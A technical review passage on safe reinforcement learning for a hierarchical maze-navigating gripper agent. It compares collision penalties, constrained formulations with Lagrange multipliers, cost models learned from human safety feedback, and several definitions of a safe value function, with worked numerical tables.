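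Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, but it doesn't provide a general guarantee. They call an action dangerous if the chance of an eventual violation is at least p even under the best policy, and they assume that dangerous actions lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty formula is valid only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they state in the same appendix that q can't exceed p. The formula might still hold where dangerous actions are far riskier than all the others.

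The theorems also apply only to an agent that has found the best policy using exact values. Massiani and colleagues say it is an open question whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates those values. They warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and advise using the smallest one that works. In experiments by Thomas and colleagues, a larger penalty C led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent learned the task more slowly.

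In PIPER, a very large weight would not cause the numerical trouble, because the labels record only which attempt scored higher. Success scores differ by at most 15, so once w exceeds 15, the attempt with fewer collision steps is always preferred, and raising w further changes no label. The exploration problem would remain, because staying still without touching anything would be preferred to any crossing that touches a wall even once.

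### A budget instead of a weight

A designer who can't say how many steps of delay a scrape is worth may still be able to say how much contact is acceptable. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a formulation for this. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version, as Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it, adds one or more costs with limits. With a single collision cost c and a *cost budget* d, the problem is

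maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

With d = 5, the gripper may touch walls for an average of five steps per attempt. An agent that touches nothing in nine attempts and scrapes along a wall for 50 steps in the tenth still meets this limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also describe stricter kinds of constraint. One limits the probability of a bad attempt, for example by allowing more than five collision steps in at most 1% of attempts. Another applies at every step, so with a limit of 0 the gripper may never touch a wall.

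The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the budget back into a weight that adjusts itself. This weight, λ, is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. *SGPC* (2026), a method for making such training more stable, starts from the standard objective:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[Q_r] − λ(E[Q_c] − d)

Here Q_r and Q_c are the expected totals of reward and cost. Training alternates between the two parts. The policy improves its reward minus λ times its cost, and then λ changes according to how the cost compares with the budget:

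λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

where η is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

The three crossings show how this works and why it can be unstable. Let d = 5 and η = 0.01, start λ at 0.1, and suppose the agent always switches immediately to the crossing with the best score.

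| Update | λ before | Best crossing | Collision steps | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Shortcut | 12 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.17 | Clean | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | Shortcut | 12 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.19 | Clean | 0 | 0.14 |

The agent keeps alternating around the tipping point of 0.167. In the long run it takes Shortcut on five attempts out of twelve, for an average of exactly five collision steps. The best solution to the constrained problem is a policy that picks Shortcut at random with this same probability, 5/12, which uses the whole budget and is faster on average than Clean.

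A fixed weight can't produce this mixture reliably. The best policy always takes Shortcut when the weight is below 0.167 and always takes Clean when it is above. At exactly 0.167 the two paths tie, so every mixture has the same score, including always taking Shortcut, which exceeds the budget. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example in which the constraint allows a risky action at most 10% of the time, while the ideal penalty makes every frequency from 0 to 100% equally good. Their guarantee for large penalties therefore applies only when the budget is zero.

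Singh and colleagues gave the example of trajectories that "do not involve any wall collisions", which allows zero collisions. For that preference, a constraint has no advantage in principle over a large enough penalty. A constraint becomes more useful if people tolerate a little contact, or if the lower level can't yet avoid it.

### How the two approaches compare in practice

The older experiments are fairly favorable to penalties. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, in which penalty methods outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization, an influential constraint method. Thomas and colleagues tested a penalty on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, for one robot, hitting its head on the ground. The penalty method matched or exceeded the reward of several constraint-based methods with a fraction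 of the violations.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalty method also learned a model of the robot's dynamics and could use it to predict falls, while the methods it was compared with couldn't. A version with the same model but no penalty had more violations, so the penalty did help reduce them. The constraint methods also needed a lot of tuning. For one, the best value of a safety setting was 1,000 on two robots and 1 on the other two.

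Multipliers have since become the standard choice. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes them as dominant among methods that don't learn a model of the environment. Versions that reuse old experience need less data than those that train only on fresh experience, but they are less stable and their value estimates are biased. PIPER reuses old experience at both levels, so with multipliers its value estimates would probably be biased too.

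Much of the work in 2026 has tried to stop the oscillation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of it to the objective. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in λ, so the exact solution for λ jumps from one extreme to the other as the cost crosses the budget, even if the cost estimate is perfect. Adding a quadratic term makes λ change continuously with the cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a technique from control engineering that estimates and compensates for disturbances. It reports less oscillation than earlier update rules, which are special cases of its method.

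A single multiplier penalizes contact equally in every state. If the constraint applies to each state separately, each state should in theory have its own multiplier, and a neural network has to learn them all. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the ordinary update then causes severe oscillations. The remedy is again a quadratic penalty on top of the multipliers, and the resulting agent was safer and better at its tasks than leading alternatives. Separate multipliers may not always be necessary. *EigenSafe* (2025) also requires one for each state and action in theory, but in its experiments a single multiplier grew large enough to enforce the constraint.

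So the best recent constraint methods also contain a penalty. A multiplier that grows until the violations stop is in effect a penalty whose size the program finds by itself, so the designer doesn't have to guess w. But *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) observes that constraint methods suffer from unstable multipliers and too little exploration, and that both problems become severe when rewards are sparse, as PIPER's are by design.

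A changing multiplier would also make PIPER's labels inconsistent. When λ rises from 0.12 to 0.17, the preferred crossing changes from Shortcut to Clean, and a reward model trained on equal numbers of both labels learns that the two crossings are equally good. The program could avoid this by storing each attempt's collision count and recomputing all the labels whenever λ changes. Gorbov and colleagues avoid it in their two-level agent by not using labels. They train a separate network to estimate each subgoal's collision cost and put λ times that estimate directly into the higher level's training objective.

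## Can human comparisons teach an agent what counts as unsafe?

So far a detector has supplied the collision cost, but many safety preferences are harder to reduce to a signal. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a driver who leaves the lane to avoid a pothole. This is acceptable at low speed, but the same swerve at high speed on a clear road is not. A fixed limit on time spent outside the lane would get one case wrong, while a person watching could judge both.

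### What to ask people

What the agent can learn depends on the question people answer.

| Feedback | Question | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Which attempt do you prefer? | Whether speed or safety decided it |
| Safety comparison | Which attempt was safer? | Whether either was safe enough |
| Safety label | Was this attempt acceptable? | Which of two unacceptable attempts was worse |

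PIPER's reward model learns from overall preferences. For example, a person might watch two crossings of the maze and prefer the one that is both faster and free of contact.

| Crossing | At the goal by | Collision steps | Score if only delay matters | Score if only contact matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | check 8 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Rejected | check 10 | 12 | −9 | −2 |

The last column subtracts 1/6 for each collision step. Both ways of scoring give a gap of 2, so under the Bradley–Terry model both predict this preference with probability 0.88. The agent therefore can't tell from the person's answer whether the rejected crossing was worse because it was slower or because it was less safe. The difference matters when comparing Clean, which arrives by check 10 without contact, with Shortcut, which arrives by check 8 with 12 collision steps. Shortcut scores 2 higher if only delay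 matters, but Clean scores 2 higher if only contact matters.

Asking a person which of the same two crossings is safer keeps delay from affecting the answer, provided the person can ignore it. The agent can also learn from a safety label whether 12 collision steps are too many.

Collecting more overall preferences would help if they included pairs in which speed and safety conflict. But a model trained on them would still give a single score with the trade-off built in, so a designer who later wanted a more careful agent would have to collect new labels. With separate reward and cost models, the designer can change the weight or the budget and keep the labels.

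*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2024) introduced this separation for language models. People compared pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled answers as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness data to train a cost model that served as a constraint.

*Safety through Feedback in Constrained RL* (Reddy Chirra et al., 2024) applies safety labels to control tasks. Its method, RLSF, learns to classify individual states as safe or unsafe from labels on longer stretches of behaviour. A stretch labelled unsafe counts against every state in it, so long stretches make many harmless states look unsafe. The researchers used labels on whole trajectories in simple tasks and on single states in complex ones. RLSF also needs a limit, set in advance, on the total amount of unsafe behaviour allowed.

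### A correct ranking with the wrong average

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn the cost and the limit from feedback. Each query shows two attempts and collects a comparison of their safety, along with a safety label for each. A neural network estimates the cost of each state-action pair, and the discounted sum of these costs over an attempt is the attempt's estimated cost, Ĉ. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two attempts' estimated costs into the probability that one is safer than the other.

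The safety label works as a comparison too. The other side of the comparison is an imaginary attempt that lies exactly at the limit and has an estimated cost of 0, so

P(acceptable) = σ(−Ĉ)

where σ is the logistic function. Acceptable attempts should end up with Ĉ below 0 and unacceptable ones with Ĉ above 0. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping its average Ĉ at or below 0.

Learning what counts as unsafe from human comparisons can fail even when the network gets every comparison and every label right. Suppose the true limit is an average of five collision steps per attempt. In nine of ten attempts the gripper touches a wall for two steps, and in the tenth it gets stuck for 62, so the average is eight.

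| | Each of nine attempts | The tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True collision steps | 2 | 62 | 8 |
| True cost minus the limit | −3 | 57 | 3 |
| Estimated cost Ĉ | −1 | 4 | −0.5 |

The estimates rank the tenth attempt last and give it the correct sign. But the true average is above the limit and the estimated average is below it, so the agent has no incentive to change its behaviour.

Training does little to correct this. With a gap of 5 between the estimates, the model already assigns a probability of 0.993 to an ordinary attempt being safer than the tenth, so raising the tenth attempt's estimated cost from 4 to 57 would hardly reduce the loss. The model can fit the comparisons by getting the order right, but the constraint depends on how large the costs are.

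The problem is worst when costs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few attempts are far more costly than the rest. Li and colleagues argue that this is common in safety tasks because one violation tends to lead to more. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is still close to it and is likely to hit something again. They used a plain Bradley–Terry model to estimate the costs of 5,000 trajectories from a navigation task. The estimated distribution was roughly symmetric and its average was below the limit, although the true average was above it.

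### The dead zone

The proposed remedy changes the loss for unacceptable attempts. An estimated cost just above 0 is no longer enough, because training now pushes it past a margin δ, which the researchers call a *dead zone*:

loss = −log σ(−Ĉ) for an acceptable attempt
loss = −log σ(Ĉ − δ) for an unacceptable attempt

For an unacceptable attempt with Ĉ = 1, training pushes the estimate up with a strength of 0.27 without the dead zone and 0.5 with δ = 1. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unacceptable attempt a higher estimated cost after any number of training steps. They conclude that the dead zone also gives the distribution of estimated costs a heavier tail.

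That conclusion may be stronger than it needs to be, and the proof shows less than it seems to, because its update rule also implies that the increase is always less than δ. With δ = 1, the tenth attempt's estimate could rise from 4 to just under 5, and the average would still be below 0. Raising the average above 0 would require a δ of more than 5. In this simplified analysis, then, the dead zone raises the estimates for all unacceptable attempts by less than δ and does not recover how bad the worst ones are. A real network shares its parameters between attempts, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

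This makes the choice of δ important. In a navigation task called Goal, with a cost limit of 20, the agent's true cost was 28.1 without a dead zone, 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. Its return, the total task reward, fell from 24.6 without a dead zone to 22.5 with δ = 2. So δ acts much like a safety weight, although one value worked reasonably well across several tasks.

### A cost signal that varies enough

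A cost model can also be too flat to learn from. If all attempts have nearly the same estimated cost, the agent gets little information about which behaviour to change. Li and colleagues therefore add a *signal-to-noise* term to the loss:

loss = −ζ × Var(Ĉ) / H

Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the estimated costs in a batch, H is the entropy of the preference labels (a measure of how evenly they are split), and ζ is a small weight. Minimising this term spreads the costs out. The mathematical justification is modest, since the researchers show only that a larger variance raises the upper bound on the size of the policy's cost gradient, which allows a stronger signal but doesn't guarantee one.

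In Goal, the term mainly sped up learning and raised reward. Halfway through training, the agent's cost was 18.4 with the term and 24.8 without it. By the end, the costs were almost identical, at 18.5 and 18.4, but the return was 23.4 with the term and 20.7 without it. A weight ten times larger spoiled training and cut the final return to 6.5.

### Two stages of labelling

The cost model first trains on stored comparisons, with δ fixed. It then guides the agent's training while a smaller number of new labels keep it up to date. During this second stage δ changes as well. If the labels mark 30% of recent attempts as unacceptable but the model predicts only 20%, the model is underestimating the risk, and δ should rise. (The published formula for this update compares the two percentages but doesn't contain δ, so anyone reimplementing it should check the code.)

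The new labels brought the agent's cost below the limit in two tasks. In Goal, where the limit was 20, the cost was 22.7 without the labels and 18.5 with the full method. In a harder task that involves pushing an object, where the limit was 35, the labels lowered the cost from 37.5 to 34.9.

### How well the learned constraint worked

Li and colleagues tested their method on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the three navigation tasks, a robot must reach a target, push an object or press a button without hitting obstacles. Each table cell gives the return, then the true cost.

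| Task | Cost limit | Agent with true costs | Dead-zone method | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

The plain model went over the limit by 20 to 35%, as expected from the argument about underestimation. RLSF instead overestimated cost. Its estimate in Goal was about 90 when the true cost was 8, so the agent gave up most of its reward for unnecessary safety. The dead-zone method stayed within all three limits, and its return was close to that of the agent with true costs except in Push, where it was a third lower.

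A cost model's accuracy on held-out labels is a poor guide to whether it will keep the agent safe. In Button, the plain model was right 82% of the time and the dead-zone model 80%, but only the plain model led to violations.

Underestimation mattered less in three tasks where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. The plain model slightly exceeded the limit in two and met it in the third, with a higher return than the dead-zone method. This somewhat supports the cascade explanation, since going too fast on one step doesn't trap a robot against an obstacle.

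A program, not people, labelled all of this control data using the simulator's true costs. It answered 18,000 queries for the first stage and 2,000 for the second. At three to five seconds per answer, people would need 17 to 28 hours for each task, and probably much longer, since an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The stored attempts came from an agent that had trained on the true costs, so collecting the examples also depended on the signal the method is supposed to replace.

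Human answers would also be less consistent. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random in Goal, the distance between the estimated and true cost distributions rose from 16.8 to 36.8, still below the plain model's 60.1. At 30%, the dead zone no longer helped. The only test with human labels used a small language model and the *Safe RLHF* data. Another language model judged the trained model's answers more harmless than the starting model's in 82.1% of cases, compared with 76.5% for the original *Safe RLHF* method. That is encouraging, but the test didn't involve a moving agent, which can get stuck against a wall.

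### From a rejected attempt to the step that caused it

In the dead-zone method, acceptable attempts have negative estimated costs, so several very safe crossings can offset a bad one. This makes the method poorly suited to someone who wants the gripper never to hit a wall. Low and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing no negative costs and limiting the share of unacceptable attempts. They use only safety labels, with no comparisons, and try to identify which step caused a rejection.

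The TraCeS method assumes that a violation is permanent, so later good behaviour can't make the attempt acceptable again. A network reads the attempt one step at a time and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each step. The product of these numbers is the estimated probability that the attempt is still acceptable. Here is a hypothetical example with four steps.

| Step | Factor | Probability so far | Cost, −log(factor) |
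|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0 |

The network learns that step 3 was bad by comparing many attempts, without anyone labelling that step. Behaviour common in rejected attempts and rare in accepted ones gets a low factor, while behaviour common in both keeps a factor near 1. Labels partway through an attempt help locate the violation. If the attempt was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation must have happened between steps 21 and 40.

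The agent must then keep its average total cost below −log d, where d is the desired share of acceptable attempts. With d = 0.9, the limit is 0.105. This is stricter than requiring the average probability of an acceptable attempt to be above d. Suppose the network gives 95% of attempts a probability of 1 and the other 5% a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.95, which is above 0.9, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit. This happens because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). If the estimates are accurate, an agent that meets the limit therefore achieves at least the desired share of acceptable attempts.

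#### Results and label counts

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, with labels computed from a hidden limit of 25 violation steps. The agent averaged fewer than 25 violation steps in all 12 tasks. A simpler baseline, which tried to learn a violation score for each step and a limit separately, did so in only five. TraCeS used between 2,627 and 8,832 labelled trajectories per task, and the baseline used 6,000 or 12,000.

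RLSF did much better than in the experiments by Li and colleagues. It met the limit in seven of the eight tasks where it could run, and on a two-legged robot called Walker2d it had a higher reward and a much lower cost than TraCeS (0.3 compared with 24.1). The improvement is more likely to have come from receiving labels every 20 steps, as TraCeS did, than from being given the limit. TraCeS was not given the limit, but RLSF had been given it in the earlier experiments too. Its earlier failure may therefore have been due more to labels on whole episodes than to the method in general, although most of the tasks were also different.

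The average costs reported for TraCeS don't show whether it met its constraint, which was supposed to make 90% of attempts acceptable. On a task in which a ball runs down an avenue, the average cost was 24.7, so close to the limit of 25 that many individual attempts could have gone over. The main results don't report the share of acceptable attempts.

A 1,000-step trajectory with a label every 20 steps has 50 labels. A person could supply them all by marking the first point at which the attempt became unacceptable, but would have to watch closely enough to find it. The label counts exclude labels used to pretrain the network on an existing dataset. This pretraining wasn't essential, since the agent still ended below the limit on four tasks without it.

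With only 1,000 labelled trajectories per task, TraCeS stayed below the cost limit of 25 in all 12 tasks, although its reward on Walker2d fell by a quarter. It selected the trajectories whose estimated costs were most uncertain for labelling. When the researchers selected trajectories at random instead, the agent exceeded the limit in two tasks. Labels given only at the end of each trajectory were much less informative. Even with 5,000 of them, the agent exceeded the limit in two of four tasks, with an average cost of 50.8 in one.

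In a small study, one person watched a simulated two-legged runner and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. The agents received no task reward, so they had to learn to stay upright from these labels alone. After 100 labelled trajectories per run, TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 test attempts, RLSF in 15 and the simpler baseline in 10. With three runs per method, the difference between 20 and 15 could easily be chance. Still, the study shows that a manageable number of labels from a person can teach an agent something about safety, at least when the failure is as obvious as a fall.

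For the maze, a cost for each step would be very useful. Its total over each 15-step turn would show which subgoal led to unsafe behavior, which the reward model otherwise has to infer from PIPER's labels. The drawback is that if a single touch makes a crossing unacceptable, further contact adds hardly any cost, so a gripper that has brushed a gatepost is penalized little more for scraping along the wall for another hundred steps.

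### When people want different things

Asking people separately about safety takes extra effort, and many existing datasets contain only overall preferences from people with different aims. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask whether an agent can still learn what these people have in common. They assume that each person's reward has a personal part and a shared part that subtracts a large penalty K for each unsafe step.

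If K is large enough, everyone prefers every safe attempt to every unsafe one. It has to satisfy

K > 2L × (largest personal reward or penalty on one step)

where L is the number of steps. No difference in personal reward over the whole attempt can then outweigh a single unsafe step. Given unlimited data, an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's preferences also ranks all safe attempts above all unsafe ones. But this assumes that nobody would accept a brief scrape to save two turns. If people do accept such trades, the safety preference becomes mixed up with how much each of them values speed.

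Another weakness of the shared reward model is that it also learns the personal parts of people's preferences. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks all attempts as that group would. With 11 possible attempts, a share above 10/11, or about 91%, is always enough, and a smaller share is enough if the groups disagree only about attempts that the dominant group ranks far apart. Suppose most people in a dataset want the gripper to go to the left-hand rooms. If a designer adds the learned reward to a new task in the right-hand rooms, the agent will avoid walls but will also be drawn to the left.

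The proposed solution is a two-level agent. A network infers a hidden variable from a batch of one person's comparisons, and a lower-level policy learns to behave as someone with that variable would like. This gives a range of skills, all of which should be safe because everyone who made the comparisons wanted safety. For a new task, the lower level stays fixed, and a higher-level policy, rewarded only for the task, learns which skill to use at each moment.

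Lin and Brown tested two versions in six simulated environments. They measured reward relative to an agent that knew the true safety costs, and safety cost relative to an agent that ignored safety.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward from mixed preferences | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |
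| Task reward plus a reward from safety comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The skills did better than adding a mixed reward, but an ordinary reward model with separate safety comparisons and no skills did best. So if a designer can still choose what to ask people, it seems better to ask about safety directly. The skill-based method is for data already collected.

It does cope well with unbalanced data. Its average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02 when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, while the mixed reward lost at least 0.1. The results of simply adding the mixed reward also depended heavily on its weight. A low weight left many violations. A high weight kept the agent safe, but it then did well only in tasks the dominant group liked.

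These labels were simulated too, and random errors in them made the skills less safe. The recorded behaviour included examples from agents trained with the true safety reward, so the skills had plenty of safe movement to imitate. They couldn't have learned to avoid the gatepost from a dataset in which every gripper scraped it.

Because the lower level is fixed, the higher level does not have to learn from records of a lower level that has since changed, and it can choose only behaviours that people liked. These are advantages over PIPER, whose higher level can choose any position on the table, including one that makes the gripper hit a wall.

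### Asking for a reason

People can also explain why they prefer one attempt to another. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, collected such reasons from real users of a car-racing game. Their method, DROPJ, begins with a simulator learned from recordings of earlier drives. A user drives in this simulator for a few minutes and deliberately includes some unsafe behaviour, which can do no harm there. The program then shows pairs of short clips from these drives.

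For each pair of clips, the user says whether each one is safe. The user picks the one they prefer only if they judged both safe. The answers become preference labels of different strengths.

| First clip | Second clip | Label for the first clip |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe and preferred | Safe | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe, with no preference | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.5 |

These are example weights, and the designer can choose others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of about 1.1 fits a label of 0.75, because σ(1.1) is about 0.75. No finite gap fits a label of 1, so training keeps widening the gap. Using labels such as 0.75 recovers some of the information that PIPER's labels lose by recording only which attempt won.

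The user's reasons can also indicate how serious each danger is. In a version of the game with potholes and other cars, a crash can count for more than a pothole, and a pothole for more than driving on grass. If a clip contains several problems, only the most serious one sets the strength of the label.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained in this way prioritise safety over other aims, but their argument is about the strength of the training signal. When the model predicts 0.5, meaning no preference either way, a label of 1 gives twice as strong a signal as a label of 0.75. That makes a preference for safety more likely, but many comparisons about speed could still outweigh a few about safety. In the experiments, the reasons could significantly improve safety during driving, or improve the kind of safety the user had emphasised, but this sometimes reduced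 performance or another kind of safety.

Labeling two unsafe clips as a tie is a weakness because it trains the reward model to score them equally, even if one crossing touches a wall for 12 steps and the other for 100. Early in training, nearly every crossing involves some contact, so most pairs would be ties. Asking people which crossing was less unsafe would be more informative at that stage.

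### What people can judge about a subgoal

In a two-level agent, annotators could also compare subgoals. *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains the higher level this way. An annotator sees two examples, each with a state, a subgoal and the same final goal, and chooses the better one or calls them equal. The reward model scores single subgoals, so training it doesn't require working out which of 15 choices made a whole crossing better.

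The researchers suggest judging a subgoal by its distance to the final goal, but they note that people may prefer subgoals close to the final goal even when the lower level can't reach them yet. An annotator sees where the gripper ought to go, but not what the lower level can currently do.

MENTOR therefore limits how far away a subgoal may be. The higher level loses reward in proportion to any distance beyond the limit, and the limit grows as the lower level gets better at reaching its subgoals. A network estimates the distance in steps, because walls can make straight-line distance misleading. In the four-room maze used as one of the test tasks, a point just behind a wall is close in a straight line but takes many steps to reach. The network also learns to assign large distances to subgoals that the lower level failed to reach.

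Zhou and colleagues report that MENTOR learned faster than earlier methods on six tasks, including the maze. A script produced most of the labels, and the comparisons were about progress. The experiments therefore show that comparing subgoals can help an agent reach its goal, but they don't test whether people can recognise an unsafe subgoal.

People could probably recognise some unsafe subgoals from a map of the maze. Anyone can see that a subgoal lies inside a wall, and most people would prefer the middle of a gate to a spot right beside the gatepost. But the map doesn't show the path the agent will take to the subgoal. Even if a subgoal in the middle of the gate looks safe, a lower level that takes corners too tightly will hit the post on the way there.

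People need to see the path to judge it. A program could show a recording of one turn, with the subgoal marked, and ask whether the movement was acceptable. Judging every turn in 1,000 crossings of 15 turns each would take 12 to 21 hours at three to five seconds per answer. Asking people to mark the first bad turn in each crossing would require only 1,000 answers, although each would take longer.

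Human-aligned skill discovery, a 2025 method, also uses human feedback on behaviour instead of targets. It trains a set of skills both to differ from one another and to score well under a reward model learned from human preferences. Without the human feedback, a search for variety can easily produce unsafe skills, because crashing into a wall also counts as different behaviour. In 2D navigation and Safety Gymnasium tasks, the method found varied skills that were safe and useful for later tasks.

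Like collision counts, judgements about recorded turns go out of date as the lower level changes. MENTOR takes its new comparisons from recent episodes, which keeps the subgoals relevant to the current higher level, and the same practice would help with safety labels. A designer could avoid repeated labelling by training the lower level first and then freezing it, as Lin and Brown do. But the lower level would then have to move safely around walls before it was frozen, because later training couldn't correct how it moves.

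## What would a safe value function estimate, and how is it learned?

A person or a collision detector can judge a turn only after the gripper has made it, but the higher level has to pick the subgoal beforehand, so it needs a prediction. Singh and colleagues propose a safe value function, V^s(s,g), that would make this prediction from the state and the subgoal. They don't specify what number it should return. At least four definitions are plausible, and which of two subgoals counts as safer can depend on the definition used.

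### Four definitions

In the formulas below, c is the collision cost of one step. The *margin* m is the distance to the nearest wall minus the smallest distance the designer accepts, so it is negative when the gripper is too close to a wall. s′ is the state one step later, and E is the average over random variation in how the lower level moves. An arrow means training moves the estimate on the left towards the value on the right.

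The *turn cost* is the expected number of collision steps before the next checkpoint:

C(s,g) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k]

The program can learn it one step at a time. With j steps left in the turn, the update is

C_j(s,g) ← c + C_{j−1}(s′,g), with C₀ = 0

The *collision probability* is the chance of at least one collision during the turn, however long the contact lasts. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, call an estimate of this kind a *safety critic* ("critic" is the usual word for a network that learns a value function). With a subgoal added, their update is

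P(s,g) ← I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γP(s′,g)

where I(s) is 1 if the gripper is colliding in state s and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − I(s) ends the calculation at the first collision, so later ones add nothing. Because of the discount factor γ, P is only roughly a probability. With γ = 0.99, a certain collision 15 steps ahead gives 0.86. With γ = 0.9 it gives 0.21, which looks like a one-in-five risk.

The *worst margin* is the smallest margin anywhere on the path, so it separates a near miss from a wide berth. It comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can stay out of danger. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, adapted it to reinforcement learning, whose value functions normally add up rewards instead of picking out the worst moment. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024),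 in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give the update for a fixed policy. In terms of margins, it is

M(s,g) ← (1 − γ)m(s) + γ min{m(s), M(s′,g)}

When γ is close to 1, this is nearly the minimum of the present margin and the worst later margin, which is the worst margin from now on.

The *episode cost* is the expected number of collision steps from now until the end of the attempt. If s_k is the state at the next checkpoint and g′ is the subgoal the higher level picks there, the update is

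T(s,g) ← c₁ + … + c_k + γT(s_k,g′)

Without discounting, this is the quantity that a cost budget limits. It depends on where the agent goes after the current turn, so the network would need the final goal as a third input, which V^s(s,g) doesn't have.

V^s should be higher for safer subgoals, so a designer would leave the worst margin unchanged and negate the other three.

### The same turn measured four ways

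Suppose a turn lasts five steps and the smallest acceptable distance to a wall is 1 cm. The higher level can pick subgoal A, next to a wall, or subgoal B, on the far side of a gatepost. On the way to A, the gripper never touches the wall but is closer than 1 cm on three steps. Each of those steps still has a collision cost of 1, because coming that close counts as a collision. On the way to B, the gripper hits the post once and then moves clear.

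| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: distance to wall (cm) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A: margin (cm) | 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A: collision cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: distance to wall (cm) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B: margin (cm) | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| B: collision cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After A, the rest of the attempt is free of collisions. B leads into a room with a narrow exit, where the gripper collides for four more steps. Without discounting, the four estimates are as follows.

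| Definition | A | B | Safer subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cost | 3 | 1 | B |
| Collision probability | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Worst margin | −0.2 cm | −1 cm | A |
| Episode cost | 3 | 5 | A |

The tie can turn into a clear preference when the lower level's movements vary. Suppose the gripper brushes a post for one step on half of its trips to one subgoal. On trips to another subgoal, it avoids contact nine times out of ten and gets stuck against a post for ten steps the tenth time. The first subgoal looks safer by turn cost (0.5 versus 1), but the second looks safer by collision probability (0.1 versus 0.5).

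The collision probability seems the closest match for someone who wants no collisions. But early in training nearly every turn involves some contact, so nearly every subgoal scores close to 1 and the scores don't help the higher level choose between them. The turn cost and the worst margin still vary at that stage.

The worst margin has a different weakness when movements are random, because averaging it over trips can hide a violation. If the worst margin is 2 cm on nine trips and −1 cm on the tenth, the average is still 1.7 cm. Ganai and colleagues consider such an average of little use when the agent must never violate a constraint. They recommend replacing the distance with a signal that records only whether a violation occurred. With that signal, the reachability update becomes the same as the update for the collision probability, apart from the sign.

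### How far ahead to look

Only the episode cost includes the narrow exit beyond B, because the other three stop at the next checkpoint. But looking further ahead can also make results worse. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright for the next H steps, and used it to correct the robot's actions. The best setting was 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and too cautious on unfamiliar terrain, and the robot tended to do worse. PIPER's 15-step turns in the maze are similar in length, although a gripper and a running robot move very different distances in 15 steps.

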